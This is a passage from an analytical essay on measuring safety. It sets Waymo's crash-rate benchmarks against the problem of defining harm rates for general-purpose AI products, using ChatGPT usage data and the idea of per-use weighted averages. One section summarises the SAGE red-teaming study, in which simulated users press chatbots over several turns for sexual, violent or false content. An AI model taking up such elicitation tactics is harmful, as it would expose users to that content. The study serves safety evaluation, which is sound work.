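The towing rule seems objective but can mislead. The federal files contain 791 crashes in which only the automated vehicle was towed, and 159 in which the other party's was. Damage can't explain the imbalance, since the automated car is usually stationary and hit by someone else. Companies tow a car that can't resume driving itself, even if its only fault is a knocked sensor. When Jang counted any tow as a sign of severity, reversing crashes looked ten times as common among automated vehicles as among human drivers. When Jang counted only tows of the other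 party's vehicle, no reversing crashes were left.

Reading crash descriptions has its own weaknesses. Jang found that the model missed 18% of airbag deployments because the company's description never mentioned the airbag. IIHS avoided this problem by taking airbag data from a separate field in the reports. The model also changed its answer in about 18% of tests in which Jang altered only irrelevant wording. Because companies write the descriptions, the model's answers tended to reflect their view of events. In 26 crashes where the points of contact showed that the automated car was the striking vehicle, the model identified it as such only seven times.

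Jang therefore kept only the two findings that held under every definition. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one car turns across another's path each made up a smaller share of automated vehicles' crashes than of human drivers'. Comparing these shares doesn't require mileage data, but it can't show whether automated vehicles crash less often.

### Unreported crashes and crashed vehicles

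Waymo takes a different approach from IIHS. It counts every injury that anyone alleges in a crash with one of its cars, and raises the human figure to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates are never reported to police. Police records would then contain 68% of the true total, so the correction divides the recorded rate by 0.68. The benchmarks in Kusano and colleagues confirm this reading. There, the correction raises the recorded rate from 1.92 to 2.80 injury crashes per million miles, close to the 2.82 that dividing by 0.68 gives.

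Waymo's current figures are 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for its cars and 3.77 for the human benchmark, a reduction of 82%. Undoing the correction in the same way, by multiplying 3.77 by 0.68, gives a benchmark of 2.56 and a reduction of 74%. The true reduction is probably nearer 82% than 74%, because human drivers certainly fail to report some injury crashes. But the 32% underreporting figure is a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that the share may differ between cities.

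A second choice is whether to count crashes or crashed vehicles. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then collide. There has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has been in one crash per 100 miles. Now suppose a robotaxi drives 100 miles and collides with someone else's car. Its company records one crash in 100 miles, the same rate as each human driver. Comparing that with the human figure of one crash per 200 miles would make the robotaxi look twice as dangerous. The correct comparison counts crashed vehicles for both humans and robotaxis, as Waymo and IIHS do.

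The mistake is easy to make because official summaries usually list crashes. In 2022 American police recorded 5,930,496 crashes involving 10,528,849 vehicles, or 1.78 vehicles per crash. Dividing the uncorrected benchmark of 2.56 by 1.78 gives 1.44, which lowers Waymo's reduction to 54%. No careful analyst would publish that figure, because it mixes units, but it is useful as a bound. It shows how far the result falls if someone drops a reasonable correction and also miscounts.

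| Human benchmark for injury crashes | All cities | Waymo's reduction | Los Angeles | Waymo's reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As Waymo publishes it | 3.77 | 82% | 2.49 | 65% |
| Without the under-reporting correction | 2.56 | 74% | 1.69 | 49% |
| Also counting crashes, not crashed vehicles | 1.44 | 54% | 0.95 | 10% |

Los Angeles has the smallest crash-rate reduction of Waymo's five cities, and the same two changes nearly eliminate it. Choices that hardly affect the pooled figures can substantially change the result for a single city.

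### Which roads, and which part of town?

Waymo and Teoh and colleagues both leave freeways out of the human figures, because Waymo's cars had driven few or no miles on them. In the cities IIHS studied, 22% of human drivers' recorded crashes happened on freeways. Matching the remaining roads is harder. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in that study happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes, though the limit was unknown for about a quarter of the human crashes. Zipper quotes Henry Liu, an engineering professor at the University of Michigan, who considers it unfair to compare a fleet that drives mostly on slow urban streets with human driving in general.

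San Francisco shows how much the area matters. It is Waymo's best city in the company's own figures, with 90% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark. The IIHS figures show only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes there. Part of the gap exists because the two figures count different kinds of crashes, and the IIHS figure for injury crashes in the city is a 76% reduction. The rest comes mostly from differences in the human crash rates used for comparison.

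IIHS used the whole urbanized area, which includes Oakland, and found 1.27 human injury crashes per million miles. The 2023 study by Kusano and colleagues used San Francisco County alone, with about a tenth of the miles, and found 3.98. Correcting for unreported crashes raised that to 5.82. Waymo's benchmark is now 6.71, partly because the company weights each part of the city by how much its own cars drive there, and busy central districts have more crashes. The years and data differ a little between these sources, but the choice of area changes the benchmark by a larger factor than the other two adjustments combined.

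Teoh and colleagues defend the wider area as a reasonable comparison that other researchers can easily reproduce. The county is a closer match for judging a fleet on the streets it uses, and the institute's 35% probably understates Waymo's advantage in San Francisco.

The choice of benchmark also explains most of the variation between cities in Waymo's data. Its cars' injury-crash rate ranges only from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles, while the benchmark ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. The percentages therefore mainly reflect differences in the cities' human drivers and streets, rather than in how well Waymo's cars drive there.

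The close agreement on injury crashes overall, 81% from IIHS and 82% from Waymo, is partly luck. Waymo's figures for both its own cars and human drivers are about two and a half times those from IIHS. Waymo counts minor and alleged injuries that IIHS usually judged too slight to report, but it also raises the human rate, so the two differences nearly cancel out.

The comparison doesn't match all driving conditions. Waymo can't adjust for time of day because the human mileage data are annual averages. Crash rates are higher late at night, so the comparison is unfair to Waymo if its cars drive a larger share of their miles at night than people do. Waymo's early service also avoided thick fog and heavy rain, which human drivers can't always avoid, and that biases the comparison in Waymo's favor.

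Waymo must also decide how many software versions to pool. Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon, told Zipper that companies should "reset the odometer" after a major update, because a bad release could make the cars dangerous overnight. Waymo responds to such criticism by saying that dividing the mileage into smaller slices weakens the statistics. The IIHS figures fell from 1.75 police-reportable crashes per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024, so they show no sign that safety got worse, but a yearly average could hide a few bad weeks.

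### Empty cars

A human-driven car always has at least one person in it who could get hurt, but a robotaxi is often empty. Of the 64 driverless Waymo crashes in the IIHS study, 31 involved an empty car. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* estimates how much this affects crash severity. Somebody was hurt in 66% of the human crashes in Jang's comparison but in only 28% of the driverless ones, a gap of 37.5 percentage points. Counting only driverless crashes with someone in the car raises the driverless share to 44% and narrows the gap to 21.8 points. Empty cars therefore explain about 42% of the original gap.

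That 42% describes how severe a crash is once it has happened, so it can't be subtracted from Waymo's 82%. The IIHS counts allow a rough estimate of the effect on the injury-crash rate. Six of the 31 crashes with an empty car involved an injury or an unknown outcome, against 15 of the 33 with people inside. If the share had been the same for empty cars as for occupied ones, the total would have been about 29 instead of 21. The same increase would raise Waymo's injury-crash rate from 0.67 to about 0.93 and shrink the reduction from 82% to 75%. The sample is tiny, and as Jang points out, trips with passengers may differ in route and time of day from trips without them.

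Waymo's airbag figure is a better answer than this estimate. Crashes with an airbag deployment in any vehicle are also 82% below the benchmark, and airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car. That benchmark isn't corrected for unreported crashes either, so the airbag figure avoids two of the disputed choices.

A crash-rate comparison should adjust for empty cars if it measures how well the software drives, but not if it measures how many people get hurt, because nobody can be hurt in an empty seat. A comparison of injuries should also account for the extra traffic that empty cars create. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* cites a report that Waymo's cars spend nearly 15% more time driving around empty than Uber and Lyft cars do. Those miles carry nobody, but they enlarge the denominator and so lower the crash rate.

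Waymo argues that it would have to raise total driving by more than 80% to cause a net increase in crashes. Whether crashes increase depends on what its trips replace. At injury-crash rates of 0.67 for Waymo and 3.77 for human drivers, each Waymo mile must replace about a fifth of a mile of human driving to keep the number of injury crashes unchanged. A taxi ride easily does this if it replaces a private car journey, but not if it replaces a train journey.

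### Harms outside the count

In October 2025 a Waymo car allegedly ran over KitKat, a well-known cat in San Francisco, and Semafor described calls to take the cars off the road. No person was hurt, so an injury-crash rate doesn't include the incident. It also leaves out more serious problems. Zipper describes cars that drove into flood water, through an active police scene where officers had drawn their guns, and past stopped school buses. During a power cut in December, many cars stopped and jammed major junctions. Streetsblog also describes cars parked in bike lanes and cars blocking emergency vehicles. Someone could die because a stationary robotaxi delayed an ambulance, even if there was no collision.

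Official bodies learn of some of this through recalls and investigations. Waymo issued a voluntary recall over the school buses, and Semafor mentions an earlier recall of more than 1,200 vehicles after repeated collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers. The National Transportation Safety Board opened an investigation after a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old in a school zone and caused minor injuries. An injury count would include that collision, but it would include a car passing a school bus while children cross only if the car hit a child.

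Human drivers also pass school buses illegally and get in the way of ambulances, and nobody has published a rate per mile for either people or Waymo, so these incidents don't show that Waymo is worse. They do show that a crash rate leaves out part of what most people mean by safe driving, and that even self-driving cars cause harms that haven't yet been measured as a rate.

### How large an error would reverse the result?

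The best reply is that Waymo's advantage is large enough to survive these judgment calls. For injury crashes, the human benchmark would have to be 5.6 times too high for the advantage to disappear. Removing the under-reporting correction, making the unit error and adjusting for empty cars would together still leave Waymo about 36% below the benchmark. The result is less secure in Los Angeles, where the same three changes would put Waymo about 25% above the benchmark, though without the unit error it would stay about 30% below.

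Other methods give similar results. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, which found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury than among human drivers generally. Compared with drivers of recent models, which have better safety equipment, the reductions were 86% and 90%. Liability claims depend on who was at fault and crash counts do not, so the two methods have different weaknesses. Waymo's *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) divided crashes over 56.7 million miles into 11 types and found none in which its cars did significantly worse than the human benchmark.

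Crash-rate comparisons can also be unfavourable to self-driving cars. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* found that in San Francisco, the driverless cars of Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that has since closed, crashed considerably more often than human drivers, while Waymo's crashed less often. The comparison would not have separated the two companies if its judgment calls always favoured the machine.

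This agreement is weaker than it looks because the IIHS study and Waymo's own crash-rate studies depend on the same mileage, which Waymo chooses to publish, and on Waymo's reports of its own crashes. An error in the mileage or the reports would therefore affect all of the studies. Liu told Zipper that he had seen no unbiased, transparent analysis of the cars' safety. Waymo rejected that complaint and pointed to its public data. The IIHS study, which appeared six months later, answers part of the complaint because its authors don't work for Waymo and decided for themselves which crashes to count.

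When the difference between Waymo and human crash rates is small, these judgment calls still determine the result. For crashes with any damage in San Francisco, different human benchmarks gave opposite results. IIHS counted 25 police-reportable Waymo crashes there, compared with about 38 expected for human drivers, so counting 14 more Waymo crashes as police-reportable would remove the difference.

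Crash rates therefore do contain many judgment calls, but that doesn't make them arbitrary. Anyone who disagrees with the IIHS researchers can apply a different rule to the same federal reports and see what changes, as Jang did. Evaluators who wanted a harm rate for general-purpose AI would face the same kind of decisions about which harms are serious enough to count and how many go unreported. Those decisions alone wouldn't prevent a useful rate if somebody had recorded the individual cases and the difference the evaluators were looking for was large.

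## Do deployed AI products have narrow purposes?

People mostly use language models through products that companies have built around them, and the company usually states what its product is for. A support bot answers questions about orders, a clinical note-taker turns a consultation into a draft record for the doctor to check, and a coding tool writes and repairs software. The company also controls what goes into the product and often knows who the users are. On this view, the claim that general-purpose AI has no fixed task applies to the model, but the product is what needs validating, and its task may be no vaguer than that of a self-driving taxi service limited to certain cities.

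Mock, Schmidt and colleagues (2024), in *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models*, a white paper from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, argue for this by analogy with ordinary software. A programming team tests whether its application meets the specification. If the team starts using code written by a model, it has no reason to drop the tests, and an application that passes them deserves the same confidence as before. They apply the same reasoning to products that call a model while running. The requirements for such a product depend on its purpose. Software that decides on loans has to meet a high standard of fairness, while software that checks factory parts usually doesn't, even if both use the same technology.

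The analogy holds only to the extent that a team can specify what the product should do. A team can write down what a payroll program should produce for a given month's hours, but it would struggle to list every acceptable reply to an angry customer. If the product has a narrow purpose, the team at least knows which replies to examine.

### Purpose in product law

Regulators already sort many AI products by purpose. The EU's AI Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, including the context and conditions of use, as described in the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Whether a system is classed as "high-risk", and so subject to heavier duties, depends largely on what it is for. Screening job applicants and scoring people's credit are two high-risk uses.

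General-purpose models fit this scheme badly. Mock and colleagues recount that, while finalising the Act, its drafters discussed whether to class these models as high-risk because their context of use is so hard to define. The final Act instead gives developers of general-purpose models separate duties, such as documentation, and requires those with the most capable models to evaluate them and report serious incidents. A company that repurposes a general-purpose system for a high-risk use becomes responsible for it as the provider of a high-risk system. The law therefore treats a general-purpose model as having no particular purpose until someone puts it to a specific use.

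American medical-device law also depends on purpose. Software counts as a device if its maker intends it for uses such as diagnosing or treating disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can infer that intention from the maker's claims, the product's design or the way the maker distributes it. But under FDA rules, a company's knowledge that health professionals use its device for something else is not enough by itself to show a new intended use. A program that drafts a doctor's notes and one that suggests a diagnosis could run on the same model and be regulated differently. A general chatbot sold without medical claims would normally stay outside device regulation, even if many people describe their symptoms to it.

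Testers can use a product's declared purpose to decide where to start. But the declared purpose covers only what the seller intended, and a harm rate has to be based on what people did with the product. The AI Act partly addresses this by requiring providers of high-risk systems to also assess reasonably foreseeable misuse. Sellers of other products have more freedom to describe the purpose narrowly and leave users responsible for other uses.

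### An operating envelope for AI

Khlaaf's 2023 proposal asks for more than a declared purpose. She claimed that the risks of general models were "intractable" to evaluate without an operational design domain (ODD) like those that developers define for self-driving cars, and she wanted developers and auditors to write an equivalent for AI systems. She compared this to aviation, where authorities certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements and have no procedure for certifying vehicles in general. She argued that evaluators should carry out one risk assessment for each intended use, and that it would be unproductive to assume they must first work out how to test a general model on every conceivable task.

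Khlaaf describes the envelope under five headings. One is the application or domain, for which she lists 17 examples, including law, human health and defence. Another is the people involved, such as end users, staff who check the model's output and people whose data trained it. A third, the "vector", is the part of the system through which harm could arise, such as the training data or the user interface. The other two are protected characteristics, such as age, disability and race, and the organisation's own assets. Assessors work through every heading, including those where they expect no problem. They list the hazards they find and score each one by multiplying its likelihood by its severity.

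This procedure identifies hazards but not how likely they are. Khlaaf leaves estimating likelihoods outside the scope of her paper and calls it an open problem, because a model's design determines how it learns, not what it learns. As an illustration, she rates biased text from a language model as a "critical" hazard that occurs "occasionally", meaning with a probability between one in a thousand and one in ten. That range is too wide for comparing two products. Defining an envelope makes it possible to measure a product's harm rate, but the measurement still has to be done.

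The headings also differ from a car's ODD because some of them don't limit where the system operates. A developer can keep a car off icy roads, but a company can't respond to the risk of racial bias by serving only one race. Listing protected characteristics instead reminds assessors who might be harmed. Even the headings that do set limits, such as the domain, are harder to enforce for a text product. A car can detect heavy rain with its sensors, but a pharmacy's ordering bot has to judge from a customer's wording whether a question about headaches has become a request for medical advice.

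Mock and colleagues consider it "practically impossible" to construct an ODD for a foundation model itself, since nobody can systematically describe every possible user input. They still propose testing each application, much as Khlaaf does. Both therefore support the view that validation is intractable for the model but more manageable for products. Neither has evidence about whether users stay within a product's defined limits.

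Khlaaf also warns that, in safety engineering, a system can meet its specification perfectly and still be dangerous, because the harm may come from the purpose itself. She criticises AI developers for assuming that a system is safe because it does what they intended. A debt-collection bot that is very good at extracting payments fulfils its purpose, but its success rate would not show whether it had pushed families into skipping meals. A narrow purpose helps evaluators decide what to look at, but they still have to choose which harms to count.

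### Testing the product instead of the model

Some evaluators have begun to test whole products. In *SAGE* (2025), Jindal, Shrawgi and colleagues at Microsoft in India argue that a standard safety test of a model can't show that every product built on it is safe. In their example, a self-harm test can give one result when the model runs as a plain chatbot and another when it runs as a cooking assistant. The safety training may not carry over to the new setting, or the talk of food and kitchens may cause the protections to fail.

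The cooking assistant is only an illustration. The researchers tested seven models, using different standing instructions to set each one up as a plain chatbot, a financial specialist and a medical specialist. Another model played users with different personalities who tried to draw out sexual content, misinformation or violent content over several turns. A further model judged the 6,300 conversations, and its verdicts agreed well with those of three human experts. At least one harmful reply appeared in 11.0% of conversations with the plain chatbot, 6.3% with the medical specialist and 3.6% with the financial specialist.

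The threefold difference in safety can't be attributed to the narrower job alone, because the researchers generated separate opening questions to suit each product. The financial specialist therefore faced different attacks from the plain chatbot, and the figures mix the effect of the product with the effect of the questions. The models, which include Llama 2 and GPT-4o, are also old. Still, the experiment shows that a model's score as a plain chatbot is a poor guide to its score in a product. The order of the three products was the same for every type of harm, and even the financial specialist produced sexual content in 7.4% of the conversations in which a user was trying to elicit it.

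These percentages measure how often a product fails when a simulated user is trying to make it fail, so they are not harm rates like crashes per mile. They rise with longer attacks, from 5.7% with at most five turns to 7.9% with seven. To estimate harm per conversation from them, an evaluator would need to know how often real users behave like that and what happened to them afterwards.

Singapore's government technology agency has applied a similar method to products that were about to go live. Goh, Khoo and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, choose the tests for each product by its intended use. For example, they skip the medical advice tests for a chatbot that teaches biology, because it is supposed to discuss medical matters. In a pilot, they ran 1,600 basic prompts and 33,600 more elaborate versions on two public-facing chatbots, which gave notably different responses. The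 score is the proportion of prompts that received a safe response.

The agency's researchers found it difficult to say what score is good enough. Acceptable risk varies between organisations, so they suggest treating the first results as a baseline and improving from there. They also warn that a product with a perfect score can still be risky, and that one with a poor score may be fit to release if, for example, users have to log in and so have less reason to attack it. Developers of self-driving cars also have trouble setting a threshold before release, but they can later compare their fleet with human drivers.

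A product's purpose does give these testers a definition of failure they would otherwise lack. Suppose a customer tells a refund bot about thoughts of self-harm and the bot replies kindly and sensibly. A general safety filter would pass that reply. Goh and colleagues point out that the company may want the bot to decline, to avoid liability for counselling people, and the reply would then count as a failure. This definition has limits, though. A flat refusal might be worse for the customer, and the conversation happened even though the product was meant only for refunds.

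Relins and Birks argued that every tool built on a general-purpose model inherits the model's troublesome properties, however specialised the tool looks. The Microsoft results partly support them, because the specialised products still misbehaved. But a product can also be safer or less safe than its model. Goh and colleagues cite earlier research in which fine-tuning a model on harmless data weakened its safety training, and letting a model look up documents made it less safe. A company therefore has to test its own product and can't rely on the model developer's safety results, good or bad.

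### What people ask ChatGPT to do

If AI products had narrow purposes in practice, their use should be concentrated. ChatGPT's use looks concentrated at first sight. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) sampled about 1.1 million conversations held on consumer accounts between May 2024 and mid-2025, and used a language model to sort one message from each by topic. Nearly 80% of use fell into three categories: practical guidance, seeking information and writing.

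OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and employs several of the researchers, now publishes similar monthly figures under the name Signals, updated quarterly. The current series samples a million messages a month from adults with individual accounts, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Data* (2026). In September 2026, the same three categories made up 69.7% of messages.

| Category | Share of messages, September 2026 | What OpenAI puts in it |
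|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 28.1% | How-to advice; tutoring and teaching; creative ideas; health, fitness, beauty and self-care |
| Writing | 21.4% | Editing the user's text; personal writing; translation; arguments and summaries; fiction |
| Seeking information | 20.2% | Specific facts; products to buy; cooking and recipes |

*The contents of each category come from the first version of OpenAI's data dictionary for Signals.*

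The drop from nearly 80% to about 70% is not good evidence that use has become more varied, because the two series differ for the months they share. For June 2025, seeking information was 24% of use in the paper and 18.3% in Signals, and OpenAI has not explained the difference. Within Signals, the combined share of writing and seeking information fell slightly, from 44.0% of messages in June 2025 to 41.6% in September 2026. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that images and other media grew to 7.8% of messages after the company released a new image generator in April.

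Use is concentrated in the table's three categories, but they are too broad to count as tasks. They cover 12 of the 24 finer topics in OpenAI's classification. Practical guidance alone includes help with a college student's algebra, ideas for a birthday party, instructions for wiring a lamp and advice about a rash. Chatterji and colleagues use the example of a runner to explain the boundary between two of the categories. A question about the qualifying times for the Boston Marathon counts as seeking information, since the answer is the same for everybody, while a request for a training plan suited to the runner's fitness counts as practical guidance.

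That boundary makes sense for studying how people use a product, but it has little to do with what could go wrong. OpenAI instructs the classifier to pick the capability the user is interested in, so a plan for an experienced runner and a plan for someone with a heart condition would fall in the same category, although the possible harm is very different. Driving situations vary endlessly but lead to a few kinds of harm, whereas the single label of practical guidance covers harms as different as a failed exam, an electric shock and a missed diagnosis.

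A use that accounts for a small percentage of messages can still involve millions of messages a day. The study found that only 1.9% of messages were about relationships and personal reflection. ChatGPT's consumer accounts were sending about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, so that share is about 50 million messages a day. A safety evaluator could hardly ignore a use of that size just because it is not among the top three.

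The sample may also miss some of the conversations that matter most for safety. Chatterji and colleagues excluded users who gave their age as under 18, users who weren't logged in, banned accounts, and conversations that users had deleted. They had good privacy and consistency reasons for this, but a conversation that went badly seems more likely than most to have been deleted.

### Use at work, and agents

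ChatGPT is sold as a general assistant, so its breadth is unsurprising. The workplace is a better test of whether deployed AI products have narrow purposes, because employers buy software for a reason and know who their staff are. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) can't provide that test because it excludes enterprise accounts and the company's coding agent, Codex. OpenAI says the figures therefore probably understate business and technical use.

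OpenAI's separate figures for business customers give some support to the idea of narrow use. How-to guidance accounts for 60% of messages from information technology and security teams, and coding accounts for almost half of those from software and data teams. Finance teams use AI for analysis and calculation. The trade publication TechInformed also cites a representative American survey in which nearly 60% of the firms that used AI in any business function used it in only one to three functions.

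Individual workers, however, often use AI for work outside their own occupations. Chin and Richmond, two researchers at OpenAI, studied more than 800,000 work-related messages from American users whose occupations they knew (*Work at the Frontier*, 2026). They matched each message to a standard US government list of each occupation's tasks. Most messages (61.5%) were generic, such as writing an email or scheduling a meeting, while 21.8% concerned the user's own occupation and 16.8% concerned somebody else's. Of the non-generic messages, 43.5% were about another occupation's work, and the share was 77% for customer-service staff and 56% for lawyers and other legal staff.

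Some, but not all, of this crossover reflects an old list of tasks and overlapping jobs. Calculating financial data was among the three most common finance tasks in all seven of the other occupations studied. Knowing who the users are is therefore a limited guide to what they will ask. An employer who gives the sales team a chatbot for drafting emails, for example, will also have salespeople using it for finance tasks, which the employer didn't plan for and where the salespeople are poorly placed to spot a mistake.

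Codex has spread well beyond programmers, even though coding tools look like the most clearly bounded of the common AI products. OpenAI's *How enterprises put AI to work* reports that the number of enterprise customers' staff using it each week has grown 108-fold in legal departments since February, 41-fold in sales and recruiting, and 5-fold in engineering. These multiples are hard to interpret without the starting numbers, and OpenAI, which sells Codex, has reason to choose flattering ones. Engineers may well still be the large majority of users. But the spread makes sense, because a system that can write and run programs can also sort contracts, clean up a customer list or fill in a spreadsheet.

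OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* reports that its coding agent, Codex, generated 64% of the tokens (the fragments of words in which models read and write) that Codex and ChatGPT together produced for enterprise customers in June. Codex's share of the jobs is probably much smaller, since an agent may write thousands of lines to complete one job. The figure is still a problem for anyone who wants to rely on the product's stated purpose, because "coding" describes how the agent works, while its purpose in a given case is whatever the user wants the code to achieve.

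### One purpose, many users

Even a product with a narrow purpose may serve very different people. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters for advice about health and personal finance. They collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to questions modelled on Reddit posts. They also recruited professionals in the two fields to invent clients with low, medium and high vulnerability, based on factors such as debt, isolation and chronic illness. An AI model then rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, once without any information about the user and once with a client's profile.

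Without a profile, the answers averaged about 5, or "safe". They scored between 5 and 6 for the least vulnerable clients but 3, or "somewhat unsafe", for the most vulnerable. The researchers then tested whether users could close the gap by saying more about themselves. They added up to five personal facts to the questions, choosing either facts that users said they would mention or facts that professionals thought most relevant to safety. Neither set closed the gap completely.

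The study is exploratory, and it did not check the AI model's ratings against a large set of human ones. The exact scores depend on the model's instructions. A model that has just read about a client's debts and illness might also mark an answer down more readily than a human adviser would. But the gap appeared for all three chatbots and in both fields, and the same advice to pay off a mortgage early is probably less safe for someone with no savings than for someone with some.

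This finding weakens tests before release more than it weakens harm rates from real use. A tester who imagines an average user will miss the risk to vulnerable ones. A harm rate from real use would include vulnerable users in proportion to their numbers, as long as somebody records what happens to them, much as an injury-crash rate includes frail pedestrians without anyone having to describe them beforehand. Narrowing the topic from all advice to financial advice solves neither the testing problem nor the recording problem, but narrowing the users sometimes does. If a bank offers a tool only to its own trained advisers, the adviser who reads the answer can ask about the customer's savings before passing it on.

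### Which products are narrow enough?

The claim that deployed products have narrow purposes is true of products that restrict what people use them for. OpenAI's *Introducing B2B Signals* describes an assistant at Travelers, an American insurer, that takes customers through reporting a loss, answers questions about their policy and collects the information needed to start a claim. Its conversations all have roughly the same goal, and each successful one ends in a claim file. Travelers could measure the share of conversations in which the assistant records a claim wrongly or misinforms a customer about their cover, and compare that with the share at its call centre. Failure is similarly easy to define for a clinical note-taker, whose input is a consultation and whose errors are things that the note omits or invents.

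Support bots with an open text box fall between narrow and general-purpose products. Their makers can define failure for the refunds and deliveries they were built to handle, but customers can type anything, so evaluators also have to test how firmly the bot turns away unrelated requests. OpenAI can sort a million messages a month by topic without anyone reading them, so a retailer can find out whether unrelated requests make up one conversation in a thousand or one in ten, and report separately how the bot handled them.

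Some deployed AI products have no purpose narrow enough to define what counts as failure. These include general assistants such as ChatGPT, the workplace versions that employers give to whole departments, and, increasingly, agents that began as coding tools. Sellers could not fix this by declaring a narrow purpose, because people use these products for many other things.

Whether "most" deployed products are narrow therefore depends on whether we count products or use. The claim may well be true of the number of products, since any company can build a claims assistant but few can build a ChatGPT. It is much weaker if we count use, because OpenAI says that more than a billion people use its general assistant, and they probably send more messages in a day than most specialised bots will ever handle. Khlaaf's remedy of one assessment per intended use is practical for the insurer. For ChatGPT,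 it would require an assessment in each of her 17 domains, and a way to combine them if anyone wanted a verdict on the whole product.

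## How much of the difficulty comes from the breadth of tasks?

Suppose evaluators could see every harm a chatbot caused, and knew how often people came to harm doing the same things without it. The main remaining difference from driving would be that people use the chatbot for many purposes. Evaluators could still calculate an overall harm rate, but it would depend on what people used the chatbot for, and showing that each use was safe would take much more evidence than estimating the overall rate. Driving has milder versions of both problems.

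### A rate is a weighted average

The overall harm rate of a system with several uses is the rate for each use, multiplied by that use's share of the total and added up:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Here r is the number of harms per unit of exposure in one use, and w is that use's share of all exposure, so the shares add up to 1.

Suppose 99% of a chatbot's conversations are ordinary and lead to 1 harm per million, while the other 1% are about something riskier, such as drug doses, and lead to 200 per million. The overall rate is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 200 = 2.99 harms per million, and the risky conversations cause two-thirds of the harm. If their share doubles to 2%, the overall rate rises by 67%, to 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 200 = 4.98, although neither kind of conversation has become more dangerous.

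The overall rate can rise while every use becomes safer. Suppose the developer improves the model so that the two rates fall to 0.9 and 150, while the risky share doubles as before. The overall rate is then 3.88, 30% higher than at the start. Using the original shares with the new rates gives 2.39, which is 20% lower than at the start and is the fairer measure of the developer's improvement.

The formula is standard in software engineering. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, calls the mix of uses the "operational profile" and defines the probability of failure as a sum over everything users might ask, weighted by how often they ask it. Two people can therefore see very different failure rates from the same program. Zhao cites an old study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the faults found would each cause a failure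 only about once in 5,000 years. Fixing a hundred of those would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while fixing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2.

Zhao studies reliability, which he distinguishes from safety because many failures are harmless. The same arithmetic applies to harms, but someone first has to decide which failures count as harmful.

### The same effect on the road

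Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. Human drivers who drove 90% of their miles in Phoenix and 10% in San Francisco would have a rate of 2.43. If they swapped the proportions, their rate would be 6.23, even though the drivers and streets were the same. Waymo's overall benchmark of 3.77 is the average of its five city benchmarks, weighted by the miles its own cars drove in each.

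The mix of driving also changes over time. In Waymo's figures to December 2025, the San Francisco benchmark was 7.47, a tenth lower than six months earlier. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it had connected its Bay Area service area and begun serving airports. The benchmark may have fallen because more of the driving was outside the dense centre. Time of day matters too. Waymo's *Do time of day and day of week matter* combined crash records with detailed traffic volumes in four counties and found that human crash rates on surface streets peaked between midnight and 4 a.m.

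Crash researchers compare crash rates over the same mix of driving. Waymo, for example, weights the human benchmark by where its cars drive. Evaluators could do the same for a chatbot if they knew the harm rate for each use. They could apply last year's mix of uses to this year's harm rates, or compare two chatbots as if both had the same mix of uses.

The mix of uses matters only if failure rates differ between them. Waymo's injury-crash rate is 0.56 in Phoenix and 0.67 in San Francisco, so moving its miles from one city to the other would hardly change its total. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) combined two sets of reading questions, giving one set a weight of 10%, 51.7% or 90%. The estimated reliability of OpenAI's GPT-4o changed noticeably with the weights, while that of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed fairly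 stable. Both models are now old, and a wrong answer to a reading question is not a harm. Rates of harm probably do differ greatly between uses, because a bad answer about chest pain can hurt someone far more easily than a bad menu translation can.

### How well does anyone know the mix?

*More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), a paper on systems that combine several language models, proposes estimating the shares from a log of past use. If the log is short, a single estimate of each share is hard to defend, so the method keeps a range for each share and carries that range through to the final claim. In the example above, an evaluator who knew only that risky conversations made up 0.5% to 2% of the total could put the overall rate between 2.0 and 5.0 per million.

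OpenAI already sorts a million ChatGPT messages a month by topic, so its log is long enough for the method. But the method also assumes that requests within a category are about equally hard, and OpenAI's categories were not designed to group requests by difficulty. They put a training plan for a healthy runner with one for a heart patient. Each category's share of requests also changes as people get used to the product. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), people had tried twice as many distinct tasks six months after signing up as they had at the start, and sent 50% more messages a day.

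The mix of uses also differs between countries. *How People Use ChatGPT: Conversation-Level Evidence from India, Nigeria, Brazil, and Pakistan* (2026) found that work made up 18.5% of conversations in its Indian sample, compared with 27% in OpenAI's worldwide study, partly because the sample was young and included many students. Health and wellness was a leading personal use in all four countries, but Nigerians also leaned towards creative writing and current affairs, Pakistanis towards translation and religious questions, and Brazilians towards self-reflection. A worldwide harm rate for ChatGPT might therefore not describe any single country well, just as Waymo's overall figure of 3.77 does not describe Phoenix or San Francisco.

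### Testing fifty uses one by one

Evaluators could avoid depending on the mix of uses by testing each use separately. If every use has a rate below 1 harm per million, the overall rate is also below 1 per million, whatever the mix, because an average can't exceed its largest component.

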